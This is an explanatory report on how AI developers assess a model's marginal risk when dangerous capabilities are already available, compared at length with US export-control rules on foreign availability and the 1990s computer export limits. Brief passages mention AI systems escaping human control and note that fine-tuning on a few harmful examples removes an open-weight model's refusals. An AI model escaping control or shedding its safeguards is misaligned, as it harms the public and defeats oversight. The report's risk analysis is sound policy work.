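# Assessing the Added Risk of an AI Model When a Dangerous Capability Is Already Available

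## What it means to credit availability

An AI developer credits availability when it lowers its estimate of a model's danger because people can already get the same help elsewhere. That help might be advice on growing a pathogen or code for breaking into a network, and the other source might be a textbook, a search engine or a rival company's model. The question is how much less a new source matters when others already exist.

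*Uplift* is the increase in someone's ability to cause harm from having access to a given model. It is measured against a *baseline*, the tools and knowledge that the assessor assumes the person has without the model. *Absolute risk* is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is available. *Marginal risk* is the risk the model adds to a stated baseline. The *credit for availability* is the amount an assessor subtracts from the risk because alternatives to the model are available.

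Many of those alternatives are *open-weight models*. Anyone can download, run and modify their weights, the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves. A capability released this way remains available because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out, a company can open a closed model later but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

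*Safeguards* are measures that stop or detect misuse. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, lists several, including training a model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers that detect misuse, and limiting who can use the riskiest features. Safeguards complicate comparisons between models because two models may have the same underlying ability, but if one refuses harmful requests and the other does not, only the second makes that ability readily available. Refusals rarely last on an open-weight model, because training it on a small number of harmful examples can undo them, as Tse and colleagues note.

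Although people fear the total risk, assessors work with differences in risk, partly because the total is so hard to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data to pin down an absolute probability. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a comparison can still be meaningful when the absolute figures are uncertain. Working with differences also avoids blaming a model for harm that would have happened without it. Criminals broke into computers before there were chatbots, so an assessor who attributed every break-in to the newest chatbot would learn nothing about that chatbot's effect.

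### The subtraction

Marginal risk is a difference between two situations:

marginal risk = (risk with the model and the baseline together) − (risk with the baseline alone)

A hypothetical attacker planning something harmful has a 1% chance of success with a search engine. An existing open-weight model raises that to 4%, and the new model under assessment would raise it to 5%.

| Baseline | Chance with the baseline alone | Chance with the new model added | Marginal risk |
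|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Search engine and existing open-weight model | 4% | 5% | 1 point |

The new model and the attacker's final chance of success are the same in both rows. Only the number the assessor subtracts differs. The credit for availability is the difference between the two results, 3 percentage points, which is how much the older model raised the attacker's chance above that with a search engine alone when it came out. The size of the credit therefore depends on how dangerous the older model is. An assessor who overrates the older model by a point will underrate the new model's marginal risk by a point, however carefully the new model has been tested.

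The table also depends on two unstated assumptions. One is that the two models together are no more useful to an attacker than the new one alone. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold in general, since models with different strengths may do more harm in combination. If the figure with both models were 6%, the new model would add 2 points to the second baseline, and the credit would shrink from 3 points to 2.

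The other assumption is that the attacker really has the older model. An attacker may not know that it can help, or may lack the computers or skill to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight release decisions, recommends that a developer list the kinds of actor a release would affect and give each one's probability of access with and without the release. If half of the attackers in the example can run the open-weight model and half have only the search engine, a single baseline would miss that the new model adds 1 point for the first half and 4 for the second, or 2.5 on average.

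*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. A rise in the success rate from 4% to 5% sounds alarming when described as a 25% increase, but not when described as a one-point increase. The effect of that one point depends on how many people try. It means one extra success per decade if ten people try each year, and a hundred extra successes per year if ten thousand do.

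*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into parameters and first estimates each one as if nobody used a language model, drawing on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. It then estimates how much risk the use of language models adds. It notes that this works differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there is no pre-AI baseline to subtract.

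That exception points to a limit on crediting availability. The essay *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI, compares AI developers to a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless does not excuse it, and the subtraction gives the same answer. If the two fail independently, the chance of at least one leak in a month is 1.99% with both running and 1% with only one. The laboratory therefore adds 0.99 percentage points of risk, so its credit for the other's existence is 0.01 percentage points.

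Accidents add up because each source can fail by itself. Deliberate misuse can be different, because an attacker who already has what they need gains little from a second copy. Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect harms such as bad health advice to grow with the number of people exposed, and they think two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping control could double the probability of an escape compared with one. An assessment can therefore credit availability with reducing a model's added risk where one source substitutes for another, which mostly means misuse.

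### Fixed and moving baselines

The two rows of the table represent two policies for setting the baseline. A *fixed baseline* includes only the tools available at a past date, such as 2021. A *moving baseline* includes whatever has been released by the time of the assessment. If the search engine was all the attacker had in 2021, the first row uses a fixed baseline and the second a moving one.

Now suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that adds 2 points or more. The new model adds 4 points against the fixed baseline but only 1 against the moving baseline, so the developer must build the safeguards only if it uses the fixed baseline. The model and its test results are the same in both cases. A developer who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can therefore decide whether it has to build the safeguards.

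Other papers draw nearly the same distinction under different names. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, for instance one with only 2023-level technology, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already released. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they referred to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also reports that developers use a mixture of baselines, including human performance.

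Even a moving baseline leaves open which models to count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* discusses whether the baseline should include a company's own products or only those of competitors. A developer that measures each model against its own previous one takes credit for availability that it created. The same paper considers counting models that competitors *will probably* release, and warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

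The right baseline depends on the question. A moving baseline is right for estimating what withholding this model would change, because an attacker who couldn't use it would turn to the best remaining alternative. But it can't show whether a 5% chance of success is tolerable, and because it resets after every release, many small increases in risk can be accepted one at a time. A fixed baseline counts the whole increase from 1%, but it attributes to the latest developer risk that earlier developers created and that withholding the latest model would not remove.

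*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mostly favors the fixed baseline. It grants that comparing a new language model with other language models, instead of with the web, could be valuable for judging a particular release. But it considers it bad risk management to make open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier open-weight releases. That seems right as a warning against using the moving baseline alone, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to calculate it.

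### How the idea entered AI policy

Marginal risk became a policy term during the debate over open weights. In 2023 a US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. Some researchers argued that such models would help people make bioweapons, run scams or spread disinformation. Others replied that much of the dangerous information was already on the internet.

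Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, published in February of that year, tried to make the two sides comparable. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt to many uses.) They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or earlier technologies such as web search. They then set out six steps, based on threat modelling in computer security:

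1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily society could build new defences or adapt old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from spear-phishing to voice-cloning scams, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said these studies were not necessarily flawed, but did not by themselves show an increase in marginal risk. A study that never measured the baseline also cannot show that the marginal risk is low.

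"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reaches different conclusions in two cases it works through. It rates the marginal risk as low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. That judgement was about the models of early 2024 and should not be applied to those of late 2026. The paper rates the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, although the capability was hardly new. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and one Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 of them. But users could fine-tune open models (train them further on chosen data) to depict a specific person, and once somebody had shared such a version, people with no particular skill could use it. Photoshop required more work, so its availability did little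 to lower the marginal risk assigned to open models.

Kapoor and colleagues left the choice of baseline open, allowing comparisons with the status quo, a more restricted release of the same model, or other reference points, including "possibly hypothetical" ones. They also said that their framework was not a complete method for deciding on a release, because it has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness.

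The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024. Commenters as different as Meta, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had urged it to look at marginal risk, and it did. In the report's *Background* chapter, NTIA counts a risk of open weights as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater than the risk from comparable closed models. It must also be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the report's scope, such as smaller ones. Finally, it must come from future open-weight models "over and above" those already released.

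The third condition is a moving baseline. NTIA adopted it because restrictions work best on models that have not been released, since no one can recall a model after its release. The agency also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another unsafe one. It used marginal risk to avoid treating open models more harshly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits, and it wanted the risks of both managed.

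The agency also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public. Their results therefore describe the baseline well but are a poor guide to the next release, and evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release. In the next chapter of *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA called quantifying marginal risk "extremely difficult" even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly. It recommended monitoring instead, using early signs such as the abilities of the leading closed models, which it expected open models to match within months or years.

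The concept spread quickly after that. In its January 2025 draft, NIST told developers to consider the tools attackers already have, including existing models, and to assess a new model against them. In the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treated safety frameworks as most useful for risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Several companies' policies now refer to rivals' models.

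In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still called it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. That November, Tse and colleagues wrote that a model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats cheap and accessible capabilities, but that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines. Kapoor and colleagues had found much the same nearly three years earlier.

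American export control is a useful comparison because officials have for decades had to weigh a similar argument, that restricting an item is pointless when buyers can get a comparable one abroad. The law gives them criteria for judging that argument. They have removed controls on that ground, so there is a record of what followed.

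## The American export-control test for foreign availability

American exporters need a government licence to ship certain *dual-use* items, which are commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. *Foreign availability* is the legal finding that buyers can get a comparable item from non-US sources in quantities that make the licence requirement ineffective. The government then usually removes the requirement, which is called *decontrol*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, gathers the evidence, and the Secretary of Commerce decides.

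### Why Congress created the test

For the first two decades of the Cold War, officials could restrict an export whether or not the Soviet Union could buy the same thing elsewhere. The United States coordinated restrictions with its allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), founded in 1949, but also controlled many items on its own. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, note that these items were mostly technologies in which the country held a virtual monopoly. Such controls stop working when the monopoly ends, and Western Europe and Japan were becoming sources of advanced technology.

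In 1969 Congress recommended that licensing officials take foreign availability into account. In 1977 it told the President not to control items available from other countries unless he determined that national security required it. This history comes from *Export Controls* (1988), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress. The Export Administration Act of 1979 kept the 1977 rule, and amendments in 1985 required the Commerce Department to turn its foreign availability division, formed in 1983, into a full Office of Foreign Availability and to issue regulations for deciding claims. The department also had to act within 90 days whenever one of its technical advisory committees certified that an item was available abroad.

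In 1985, Congress wanted to shorten the control list, mainly to help American exporters, who were losing sales to competitors whose governments had looser rules. It was not looking for a neutral measure of how much danger one more supplier adds. Wallerstein and Snyder call the evidence of lost sales "undeniable" in their text and "largely anecdotal" in a footnote.

### Legal status today

The rules are in Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. The 1979 Act that authorized them first expired in 1989. Congress revived it for short periods, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the licensing system running in the gaps, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *The Export Administration Act*. The last extension expired in August 2001.

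In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which repealed most of the 1979 Act but left existing regulations in force until changed or revoked. The United States Code chapter *Export Control Reform* (2019), which contains the new law, requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish a process for assessing foreign availability. The process must determine whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one, and whether enough of it is available to make the control ineffective. It must also include "a mechanism to address that disparity". The clause does not define the mechanism, set a deadline, provide for a presidential override or order decontrol; Part 768 covers those details.

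BIS is therefore running a procedure written for the 1979 Act under the authority of the 2018 Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Procedures* (2020), a paperwork justification, relied on the agency's general power to issue regulations under the new Act. By 2026 the agency was citing its specific duty to assess availability. The text of Part 768 is out of date. In June 2026 its opening section in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still cited the repealed Act and counted Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members since 2004, as "controlled countries". Other passages provided for review by "the former COCOM regime", which dissolved in 1994.

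Few exporters seem to use the procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, estimates that two respondents would each spend 255 hours on a submission, or more than six weeks of full-time work. A notice in the Federal Register (2001) also estimates two respondents. These figures are forecasts for paperwork clearance, not counts of claims.

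Part 768 covers only controls that exist for national security reasons. The government also controls exports for foreign policy reasons, which the Congressional Research Service says include missile technology, terrorism, and chemical and biological warfare. A finding of foreign availability doesn't by itself remove a foreign policy control. This limits the comparison with AI, since an exporter could not have used Part 768 to lift restrictions meant to stop the spread of biological weapons. Part 768 also exempts from mandatory review the encryption software that moved from the military control list to the commercial one in 1996.

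### The four criteria

A claim of foreign availability must meet all four criteria. If a foreign firm sells 20 excellent machines a year to a country whose army needs 500, the claim fails because there are too few machines, even though they are available, foreign and good.

BIS publishes a list of the evidence it has found useful for each criterion. It warns that a claim normally needs several types of evidence for each one.

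An item is *available-in-fact* to a country if someone produces it there or if the country may obtain it from a third country. As evidence, an exporter can submit to BIS an advertisement, a catalogue, proof that a manufacturer exhibited the item at a trade fair, or a letter from a named company official stating that the company legally can and would sell it. BIS also accepts sales receipts, shipping documents and eyewitness reports of the item operating in the country. It does not rank these kinds of evidence, although a receipt shows that a sale took place and a trade-fair exhibit shows only that a manufacturer hoped to make one.

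For countries that are not on the controlled list, BIS ordinarily doesn't count an item as available if they could get it only under a licence from another government that cooperates with American controls. Such an item is on sale, but a buyer whom the United States would refuse may well be refused by the other government too.

A *non-US source* is a person outside American jurisdiction. Exporters can show that a source qualifies with the names of foreign manufacturers, a list of components and where each comes from, or a report that the manufacturer has no financial or administrative link to an American company. BIS also lists a patent suit that an American producer lost, as evidence that the item comes directly from foreign technology. Components matter because American re-export controls can apply to a foreign product that contains controlled American parts. Under this criterion, if two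 American firms make the same machine, neither can cite the other's as a reason to drop the licence requirement.

A *sufficient quantity* is the amount that would make the control, or the denial of a particular licence, ineffective. For a controlled country, BIS requires foreign supply to meet military needs well enough that American exports would not contribute significantly to the country's military potential. Useful evidence includes proof of serial production, foreign inventories, spare factory capacity, and an estimate of the country's needs by a knowledgeable source. The most demanding item listed is a world market analysis covering demand, production rates, orders and several years of sales.

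Commerce told GAO that the sufficiency criterion had been difficult to interpret. Its analysts sometimes cited large-scale production or civilian use in the Soviet bloc as evidence that military needs had been or could be met. The Defense Department complained that Commerce would not share the underlying evidence and that the criterion was not getting serious quantitative analysis.

An item of *comparable quality* has the characteristics that the control list specifies. It must also be similar to the American item in function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability and service life, and "any other attribute relevant to the purpose" of the control. The last phrase ties the comparison to the reason for the restriction. Two machines may differ in ways that matter to a factory manager but not to an army, or the reverse.

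The most direct evidence of quality is a sample of the foreign item. BIS also accepts operating manuals, statements from users, an evaluation by an expert or an independent laboratory, proof that the two items are interchangeable, and a comparison of the products made with each. It considers the foreign manufacturer's reputation as well. In the 1980s, Defense also objected that Commerce treated items as comparable because they did the same job, while neglecting their measured performance. Defense called this one of the major causes of technical disagreement between the two departments.

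Part 768 also contains a less demanding test for exports to non-controlled countries, which can speed up licensing but does not remove the licence requirement. The foreign version need only be of *similar* quality, meaning "substantially alike" in key characteristics, and the buyer must be able to get it without effective restrictions. The test has no quantity criterion, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. Requiring less evidence is sensible when less depends on the decision. The list of eligible items is currently blank, however.

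### How a claim proceeds

Anyone may at any time ask BIS to assess an item for decontrol. An exporter whose licence application BIS has denied on national security grounds can instead file a claim about that sale within 90 days of the denial. Technical advisory committees can certify that an item in their field is available to a controlled country, and the Secretary can start an assessment without a request.

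The claimant should submit as much evidence as it can on all four criteria, but it doesn't have to prove the case. BIS first checks whether the evidence supports a belief that foreign availability *may* exist. If not, BIS looks for more evidence. The assessment officially begins only when BIS decides it has enough. The deadlines run from that point, so BIS can spend a long time preparing a claim before any deadline applies.

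BIS then announces the assessment in the Federal Register and notifies the Departments of Defense and State and the intelligence agencies, which must hand over all relevant information. It also seeks its own evidence from industry worldwide, foreign governments, research organizations, classified databases and trade fairs. This independent search is an important safeguard because most claimants want to sell the item. BIS weighs each piece of evidence by considering where it came from and whether other evidence supports or contradicts it.

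When a claim comes from outside the government, the Secretary must decide within four months of the official start of the assessment. Within five months, the claimant must receive the result in writing and the Federal Register must receive a notice for publication. The Secretary must decide on a committee's certification within 90 days. Assessments that the Secretary starts have no statutory deadline.

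A negative determination leaves the control in place, and the claimant can appeal. After a positive one, the Secretary removes the national security control or approves the disputed licence, unless the President issues a *national security override*. The President must first decide that the absence of the control would be detrimental to national security, and nobody can appeal the override. When an override blocks a claim of this kind, BIS must publish a short statement of the President's reasons and an estimate of the economic impact.

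An override lasts only six months, during which the US government must negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to eliminate the foreign availability. The President can extend the override by up to 12 months, for a maximum of 18, after certifying to Congress that the talks are progressing and determining that lifting the control would still harm national security. Once the talks end, BIS must remove the licence requirement except to the extent that the talks have eliminated the foreign availability.

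The override is based on the idea that governments can change foreign availability. A President who thinks an item is too dangerous to decontrol, even though foreign suppliers sell it, has to try to stop those sales. This requires more of the President than accepting the foreign supply or ignoring it.

The first item through the system was the automatic wafer saw, a machine that cuts finished silicon wafers into individual chips. Commerce published a positive finding on 8 July 1986 and six days later dropped the licence requirement for trade within the non-communist world. Sales to the Soviet bloc had to wait for CoCom's approval, and Commerce did not announce that decontrol until 18 March 1987. GAO found that clearing the cables with instructions for the American delegation to raise the matter took two of those months because Commerce and Defense disagreed.

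### Rules on how far a finding reaches

Three further rules determine what else a finding affects. One, in section 768.4(b), deals with single licences. Suppose a country's army needs 100 machines and a foreign firm can supply only ten. An American exporter could argue that refusing to sell ten is pointless, since the country can get ten anyway. If nine more exporters made the same argument and BIS accepted it each time, the country would have all 100 machines, when it could have got only ten without American licences.

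The rule is meant to prevent this. The denied-licence procedure may not be used to remove a control by "incrementally providing a country with amounts" that together make up a sufficient quantity. The Secretary will not approve a licence on availability grounds if the approval would itself make the control ineffective. When a claim about a single sale succeeds, the Secretary considers separately whether a full decontrol assessment is warranted. Officials therefore have to consider the running total as well as the next shipment. A moving baseline for AI models lacks this check, because each new model can pass by adding only a little to the one before. However, the rule covers only American exports, so foreign suppliers can still add to the total a little at a time.

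Under section 768.7(j), BIS may reopen a finding when it learns of new evidence or changed conditions, but it doesn't have to, and there is no schedule of reviews. The Secretary can restore a control if a foreign manufacturer stops production, or reverse an earlier refusal if a new manufacturer appears. Restoring a licence requirement can't bring back machines that exporters have already shipped.

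Finally, under section 768.10, when the Secretary decontrols an item because of foreign availability, the Secretary must also decontrol similar items whose functions, performance and other relevant attributes do not exceed those of the first item. A country that can buy a fast machine abroad gains little from a slower American one. The rule makes sense for items that differ mainly in degree, but it means that one wrong finding of foreign availability also decontrols similar items that are no more capable. The rule does not cover more capable items, so an exporter who wants to sell one needs a new finding for that level of capability.

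### What GAO found in 1988

By July 1987 Commerce had begun 35 assessments and completed nine. Two led to decontrol because of foreign availability: the wafer saws and a type of uncooled infrared laser detector. In three others, involving floppy disks and two kinds of spectrometer, officials concluded that the existing rules did not require a licence. The remaining four findings, on disk drives, aerial film, office telephone-switching systems and a machine for aligning the patterns on chips, were negative. GAO reviewed the programme early, and several positive findings followed in the second half of 1987.

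The work was slow. These are GAO's figures for the time each stage took, in months:

| Stage | Cases | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed assessments, start to publication | 9 | 16 | 12 | 6 to 28 |
| Unfinished assessments, time so far | 26 | 10 | 7 | 1 to 47 |
| Gathering evidence and writing a first draft | 19 | 8 | 7 | 1 to 28 |
| Defense's first review | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 7 |
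| Defense's first reply to publication | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 to 6 |

GAO compared the 16-month average with an expected 90 days. Commerce correctly objected that Congress had set the 90-day limit only for advisory committees' certifications, but its own regulations applied the same standard to outside claims. GAO counted an assessment as complete when the finding appeared in the Federal Register, while Commerce counted it once the Office of Foreign Availability had finished its part. By Commerce's count, 24 decontrol assessments were complete by October 1987. Even Commerce's more generous definition includes the long evidence-gathering stage.

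That stage took eight months on average, although the office was studying physical products with manufacturers, model numbers and brochures. The office had a budget of about $1.2 million for fiscal year 1987 and a staff of 19 that May, out of an authorized 26. It also did other work, so dividing the budget by nine would exaggerate the cost of an assessment. New analysts had to wait for security clearances, and requests for crucial information often went unanswered for weeks or months.

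Besides money, the Commerce Department had difficulty getting good evidence. The best evidence would have been records of sales, the sources and cost of components, and the Soviet bloc's military requirements. GAO pointed out that the foreign manufacturer and the Soviet buyer were the most likely to have this information, and that both were unlikely to share it with Commerce. Analysts worked instead from brochures, trade journals, users' accounts and intelligence reports. GAO examined the evidence in seven cases and thought it was probably the best that Commerce could realistically get.

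When evidence is this scarce, the default assumption can decide the outcome. To establish non-US origin, Commerce searched its licensing database, asked American manufacturers and relied on its analysts' general knowledge. If nothing clearly showed that the foreign product contained controlled American components, Commerce essentially assumed that the criterion was met. This default favoured a finding of availability, and the regulations didn't disclose it to exporters. If Commerce had required positive proof of foreign origin, it might have reached different findings from the same files.

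The people who supplied evidence usually had an interest in the answer. Exporters wanted to sell, and company officials told GAO that firms would not actively use the programme unless it led to decontrol. Ten of the 35 assessments began with submissions from industry, seven of them only after March 1987. The Defense Department had reason to fear helping the Soviet military, and officials in the Office of Foreign Availability reported that it often disputed positive findings and had never opposed a negative one.

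Those officials had long quarreled with Defense, so their account needs some caution, but GAO's case histories partly support it. Ten cases were still waiting for a decision after Defense had replied. All ten had begun as positive findings, and one had been waiting for more than three years. Defense also recommended a presidential override in four cases. The President declined in three, which involved jig grinders, wire bonders and 16-bit microcomputers. According to Commerce, Defense then asked for the decision to be reconsidered.

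This does not prove that Defense's objections were wrong. GAO read the department's evidence in only two disputed cases and found it generally inconclusive, because it rested mainly on the knowledge of engineers and consultants. Defense rejected that judgement. But even if every objection is honest, one-sided scrutiny tends to catch mistaken findings that an item is available abroad while doing little to catch mistaken findings that it is not, which only an unsuccessful claimant had much reason to look for.

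The departments didn't share their evidence well either. Commerce invited Defense staff to read its files but declined to photocopy whole case files for them, and Defense answered that it lacked the people to do so. The Energy Department did send someone, who copied a safe full of material on foreign computers. Commerce complained that Defense had never volunteered information and had refused specific requests, while Defense said it had received few, if any, requests in writing.

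To address the delays, bills that had passed the House and Senate would have given Commerce 180 or 120 days, depending on the bill, to rule on a licence applicant's claim. If it missed the deadline, the exporter would no longer need a licence. Defense opposed this because a strategic item could be exported without a licence before anyone had analysed it properly. Part 768 now sets a four-month deadline, but missing it does not automatically lift the licence requirement. When good evidence takes eight months to collect, the rule for what happens after four months can decide more cases than the evidence does.

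GAO did not judge whether Commerce's findings were correct, so its audit does not show whether the Soviet bloc could have bought enough wafer saws and infrared detectors elsewhere to meet its military needs.

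## What happened after controls were loosened: computers and chip-etching tools

Two later cases are more informative than the files GAO read in the 1980s, because the claims officials relied on could be checked against what happened next. In the first, the government loosened controls on powerful computers because it expected them to be on sale everywhere soon, and auditors later checked whether they were. In the second, it lifted controls on a type of chip-etching tool in 2015 and restricted more advanced versions eight years later.

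### High-performance computers, 1996 to 2002

The government rated a computer's power in *MTOPS*, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which may differ from its speed on a real task. A 1998 desktop computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor rated about 408 MTOPS. Computers above a certain rating needed an export licence, and the limit varied by destination.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the limits on computer exports and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, could buy any computer without a licence, while tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost none. Most of the later argument was about tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. The previous limit had been 1,500 MTOPS. Under the new rules, civilian buyers in tier 3 could get computers of up to 7,000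 MTOPS without a licence. Military buyers, and buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction, needed a licence from 2,000 MTOPS upwards.

The administration relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. The three researchers concluded that American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already widely available and impossible to control, and that the same would be true of computers up to 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. They reasoned that two years after a model went on open sale, its first owners would start replacing it and the manufacturer would lose track of the old machines. Some would reach countries that could not buy them legally, and neither government nor industry would pay the cost of stopping this.

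The Stanford study argued that a Chinese laboratory could get an American computer through a reseller, whatever the licensing rules. This differs from the foreign availability argument because the machines were American. It is reasonable to count leakage, since a leaked machine calculates as fast as a legal one, but the leakage has to be measured. When GAO examined the study in 1998, it found no empirical evidence that the computers were beyond control. The researchers had not estimated what tracking them would cost, and their estimates of the number of machines at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when the researchers considered anything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

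The two departments had also asked the researchers to assess what countries such as China could do with these computers. The researchers could not do this because the government did not collect the necessary information, and they recommended that it start. The administration raised the limits without waiting. In June 1998, two and a half years later, the Energy Department finished a study of the effect on nuclear weapons programmes. The department expected China's programme to gain the most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests.

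GAO also looked at who was selling these computers abroad, using the statutory description of foreign availability. Most overseas sales were by subsidiaries of American companies, which had to obey American export rules, so counting sellers by location would have greatly exaggerated the foreign supply. The only global competitors were three Japanese companies, two of which reported no sales to tier 3. A German company had made a few such sales, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had export controls similar to the American ones. China, India and Russia built their own computers in small numbers. American officials believed that none exceeded about 2,500 MTOPS, although China had announced one of 13,000.

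American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no sales in tier 3 to foreign rivals. This is strong evidence, because companies that wanted looser controls had every reason to report lost sales. But GAO asked after the 1996 change, when the companies could already sell many of their machines to civilian buyers in tier 3 without a licence. Rivals might have won some of those sales under the old limits. A 1995 Commerce market study makes that less likely, since it found that American companies already dominated the world market.

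Commerce replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. GAO pointed out that in March 1998 Commerce itself had told Congress to set control levels above foreign availability. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, then a separate agency, added that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. India's computers, for example, ran on American microprocessors. An AI developer is in a similar position if it publishes a model's weights and then cites models that others built from them as evidence of availability.

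Exports grew quickly after 1996. Commerce issued 395 licences for these computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, while exports to tier 3 countries rose from 25 machines to 171. GAO warned that looser controls might not account for all of the change. By September 1997 exporters had shipped 77 computers to China without individual licences. The new rules left exporters to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military, and some officials and companies doubted that exporters could tell the difference in China. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 IBM East Europe/Asia pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and was fined the maximum, $8.5 million.

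Congress partly reversed the change in late 1997. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department about any planned sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and the government had ten days to object. Congress also required the President to justify each further increase in the threshold with a report on the availability of such computers from other countries, their military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.

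### Limits based on forecasts

The limits kept rising, and officials tied each of these increases to computers that they expected to be common soon:

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | What officials expected |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Computers of this power widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | An eight-processor Pentium computer on the market in mid-2000 |
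| August 2000 | 28,000 | An eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS widely available in early 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A 32-processor Itanium server widely available in early 2002 |

The President also raised the limit to 20,000 MTOPS earlier in 2000, and it had reached 85,000 by the end of 2001.

GAO could not tell whether the computers whose controls were loosened in 1999 were beyond control, because the administration had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The Defense Department wrote that manufacturers would produce four- and eight-processor computers in the millions, but it had used an industry study that forecast sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor ones. The administration had suggested that customers could upgrade their computers without the manufacturer's help, but three of the largest sellers told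 GAO that customers had to come back to them to have a Pentium III processor modified before adding it. When GAO recommended that Commerce define the two terms, Commerce answered that they required judgement.

Officials had reason to use forecasts, because mass-market processors were improving so fast that a limit based on machines already on sale could be out of date within months. To keep the limit current, Sandia National Laboratory, one of the government's nuclear weapons laboratories, suggested a review every six months. Commerce would check which American processors had entered mass production in the previous 180 days and set the limit as a multiple of their power. A company might first have to show 100 or 500 sales within the United States.

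GAO listed this among a dozen ideas without judging whether they would work, and reported doubts about the reliability of sales data. One official objected that the scheme had no basis in national security. Still, the limit would have trailed the market by only a few months and been based on completed sales. An AI developer could follow the same rule by not counting a rival's model as already available until the rival has released it.

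### Single machines and clusters

In December 2000 GAO raised a different problem, that people could get around the limit on single computers by linking ordinary, uncontrolled ones into a *cluster*, which divides a large calculation among them. A Commerce advisory committee had reported in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President announced in August 2000. India, a tier 3 country, already had such clusters. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

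The President's reports to Congress had mentioned clusters, but the administration had not taken them into account when it set the limit. Leaving them out understated what buyers could get, whereas treating American subsidiaries as foreign suppliers would have overstated it. An assessor who tests AI models one at a time, without the software tools and other models that people combine them with, could make the same mistake as the administration.

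A cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was not necessarily as good as a single machine with that rating. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster is harder to operate than to build. Without a vendor's software, the staff running it have to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. The MTOPS rating did not account for these difficulties, and it was a poor guide even to single machines. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that actual performance differed from the rating by as much as a factor of two, and they expected the gap to widen.

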